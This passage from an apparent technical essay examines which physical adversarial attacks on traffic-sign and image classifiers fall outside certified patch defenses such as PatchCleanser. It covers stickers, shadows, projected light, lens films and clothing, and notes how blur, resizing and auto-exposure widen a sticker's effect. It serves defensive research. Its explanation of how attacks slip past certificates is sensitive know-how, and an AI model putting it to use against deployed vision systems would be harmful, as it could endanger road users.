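Even a large patch may not cover every pixel this attack changes. Yuan and colleagues simulate the lamp by brightening the whole sign, and the inked area more. If a real lamp also changes the sign outside the ink, the image falls outside the patch set, however small the inked circle is.

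A shadow also changes only part of the picture, but that part can be large. In Ji and colleagues' digital comparison, a shadow attack succeeded about as often as the edge patches, but its average change per pixel value was three times as large. The patch set allows far more choice of content than a shadow has, because a shadow can only darken what is already there, but the patch area may be too small to cover the shadow. A verifier for fixed-color or limited-contrast occlusions may be a better starting point for shadows.

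Projected light fits the single-patch threat model only if the lit area is small and the rest of the sign stays unchanged. A projector can cover the whole sign, although Yuan and colleagues estimate that suitable equipment costs $1,500 or more, and ambient light limits the projection's effect. Other attackers shine a laser into the camera to produce colored stripes across the image. A stripe can cross every vertical band of the image, and only a very large square patch would contain it.

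Translucent stickers on the lens affect the picture in a different way. Wei and colleagues describe one that made a detector miss stop signs while it still identified other objects. A film of opacity α and color c changes each pixel value x to

(1 − α)x + αc,

so it changes the value by at most α. At 10% opacity, that can be 25 steps out of 255, three times the common L-infinity bound of 8. A film over the whole lens therefore lies outside both the patch set and the usual L-infinity ball. The attacker also needs access to the car's camera, which Yuan and colleagues consider unrealistic.

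### Which set contains which attack

The table gives the smallest suitable set for each attack in a close view of the object. A dash means the works discussed here report no comparable success rate.

| Attack | What it changes | Reported success | Set that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal patch (Brown and colleagues) | One compact sticker | "Toaster" at 99% confidence in one demonstration | One patch, if small enough |
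| Stickers on a stop sign (Eykholt and colleagues) | Several parts of the sign | 84.8% of video frames | Several patches |
| Eyeglass frames | 6.5% of the image | Over 60% errors despite L-infinity training | Several patches or frame-shaped masks |
| Edge patches (Ji and colleagues) | A ring, under 10% of the image | 80% to 92% digital, 78.3% printed | None |
| Whole-sign poster | The entire sign | – | None |
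| Shirt and trousers (Zhang and colleagues) | Most of the body | About 96% undefended, at least 64.8% defended | None |
| Fluorescent ink (Yuan and colleagues) | About 17% of the sign, plus any effect of the lamp | 75% to 100% changed labels | One large patch at best |
| Shadow | Often a large part of the sign | Similar to edge patches in digital tests | Usually none |
| Projected light | The lit area | – | One patch for a small spot, otherwise none |
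| Translucent sticker or film on the lens | Up to the whole image | – | None |

None of these attacks fits within a small L0 ball at this distance. The best median certified radius on ImageNet is 16 pixels, which reliably covers a 10 cm sticker only if the 75 cm sign is at most 22 pixels wide in the image.

### When the sticker hides the object

A certificate requires the label to stay the same for every patch, even if the patch removes what the label describes. For example, two photographs might differ only in the speed limit shown, 30 in one and 80 in the other. Two strokes on the left turn the 3 into an 8. On a 75 cm sign, the strokes might fill an area 8 cm wide and 24 cm high, which two 12 cm squares can cover, one above the other.

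If an attacker adds only the upper stroke to the 30, the sign looks like a 90. Removing only the lower stroke from the 80 gives the same picture. This picture belongs to both patch sets, so no model can have valid certificates for both signs against 12 cm patches, which cover only 2.6% of the crop. A human would also read a different number, so a missing certificate here isn't a defect of the model.

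In the junction photograph, a 64 × 64 patch can cover the entire stop sign with a plain gray board. If the model is certified for the label "stop sign", it must still give this label when only the pole and the junction remain visible. That is useful if a vandal covered the sign, but wrong if a road crew covered it on purpose.

Wu and colleagues avoid these cases by considering only attacks that alter a small part of the object. The patch set limits the patch's size but not how much of the object remains visible. Benchmarks count these images as failures to certify, although some of them have no label that a model should preserve.

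### Effects beyond the sticker's edge

A sticker can also change pixels that it doesn't cover. Suppose a distant sign is 25 pixels wide in the camera's picture, and the software enlarges it to 224 pixels. The 10 cm sticker is 3.3 camera pixels wide, so it can overlap five pixels across and five down. Bilinear enlargement calculates each new pixel from the nearest camera pixels, so the sticker can affect a square 54 pixels wide instead of 30. That square is 5.8% of the crop instead of 1.8%, and a 32 × 32 certificate no longer covers it.

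A defender can avoid this problem by applying the masks before enlarging the image. PatchCleanser's proof treats everything after the masking as part of the classifier, which would then include the resizing. The masks would have to hide 5 × 5 of the sign's 25 × 25 camera pixels, or 4%.

Lens blur and shadows change pixels beyond the attached sticker or object, but they stay close to it, so a larger assumed patch can include them. Blur occurs in the lens, before any software can process the image. If it spreads light by two pixels in each direction, a sticker that touches 31 pixels across its width affects 35. A box 3 cm thick, lit at 45 degrees, casts a shadow 3 cm long, or about nine pixels in the tight crop.

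When a camera sets its exposure automatically, a sticker can change the whole image. A white sticker covering a black area that makes up 2% of the picture can raise the average brightness from 0.50 to 0.52. If the camera restores the old average, everything else darkens by about 4%, so a pixel at 200 falls to about 192. Neither a patch certificate nor an L-infinity certificate covers this combination of a sticker and a faint change to every pixel. Fixing the exposure independently of the sticker would prevent this, but an outdoor camera has to adjust to changing light.

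The cropping program can cause a similar problem. If the sticker shifts the detected edge of the sign by one pixel, the crop shifts too, and almost every pixel value near an edge or letter changes. A certificate for the classifier assumes that the crop stays in place, so a guarantee for the whole system would have to cover the cropping program too.

### The price of larger and more numerous masks

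Defenders can adjust the patch set. A wider mask allows for blur and resizing, additional masks handle separate stickers, and specially shaped masks can fit glasses or borders. However, the classifier must still recognize the image from the part left unmasked.

A certificate for 64-pixel patches would cover the 54-pixel influence of the enlarged sticker, but PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet is 16 points lower for 64-pixel patches than for 32-pixel ones. Xiang and colleagues certified fewer than half of the images against two separate patches, and the two 10 cm stickers on the cropped sign are each almost twice as large as the patches in that test.

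If separate 64-pixel masks are used to hide the two stickers, certification has to test copies with up to four masks, which can hide 33% of the sign. With 36 mask positions, this takes 66,711 copies. If the defender assumes that the stickers are level or directly above one another, six horizontal and six vertical bands, each 63 pixels wide, are enough. Certification then takes only 78 copies, but two bands can hide 56% of the sign, and a single band might not cover both stickers if they are placed diagonally.

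Wider masks can't defend against posters, clothing or a film on the lens, because to hide everything the attacker changed, they would have to cover the whole sign, most of the person or the entire picture. A defense against these attacks has to use the altered pixels or information from another source. Yuan and colleagues suggest detailed road maps that record the position and meaning of each sign, although a car would still need its cameras for temporary signs and changes not yet on the map.
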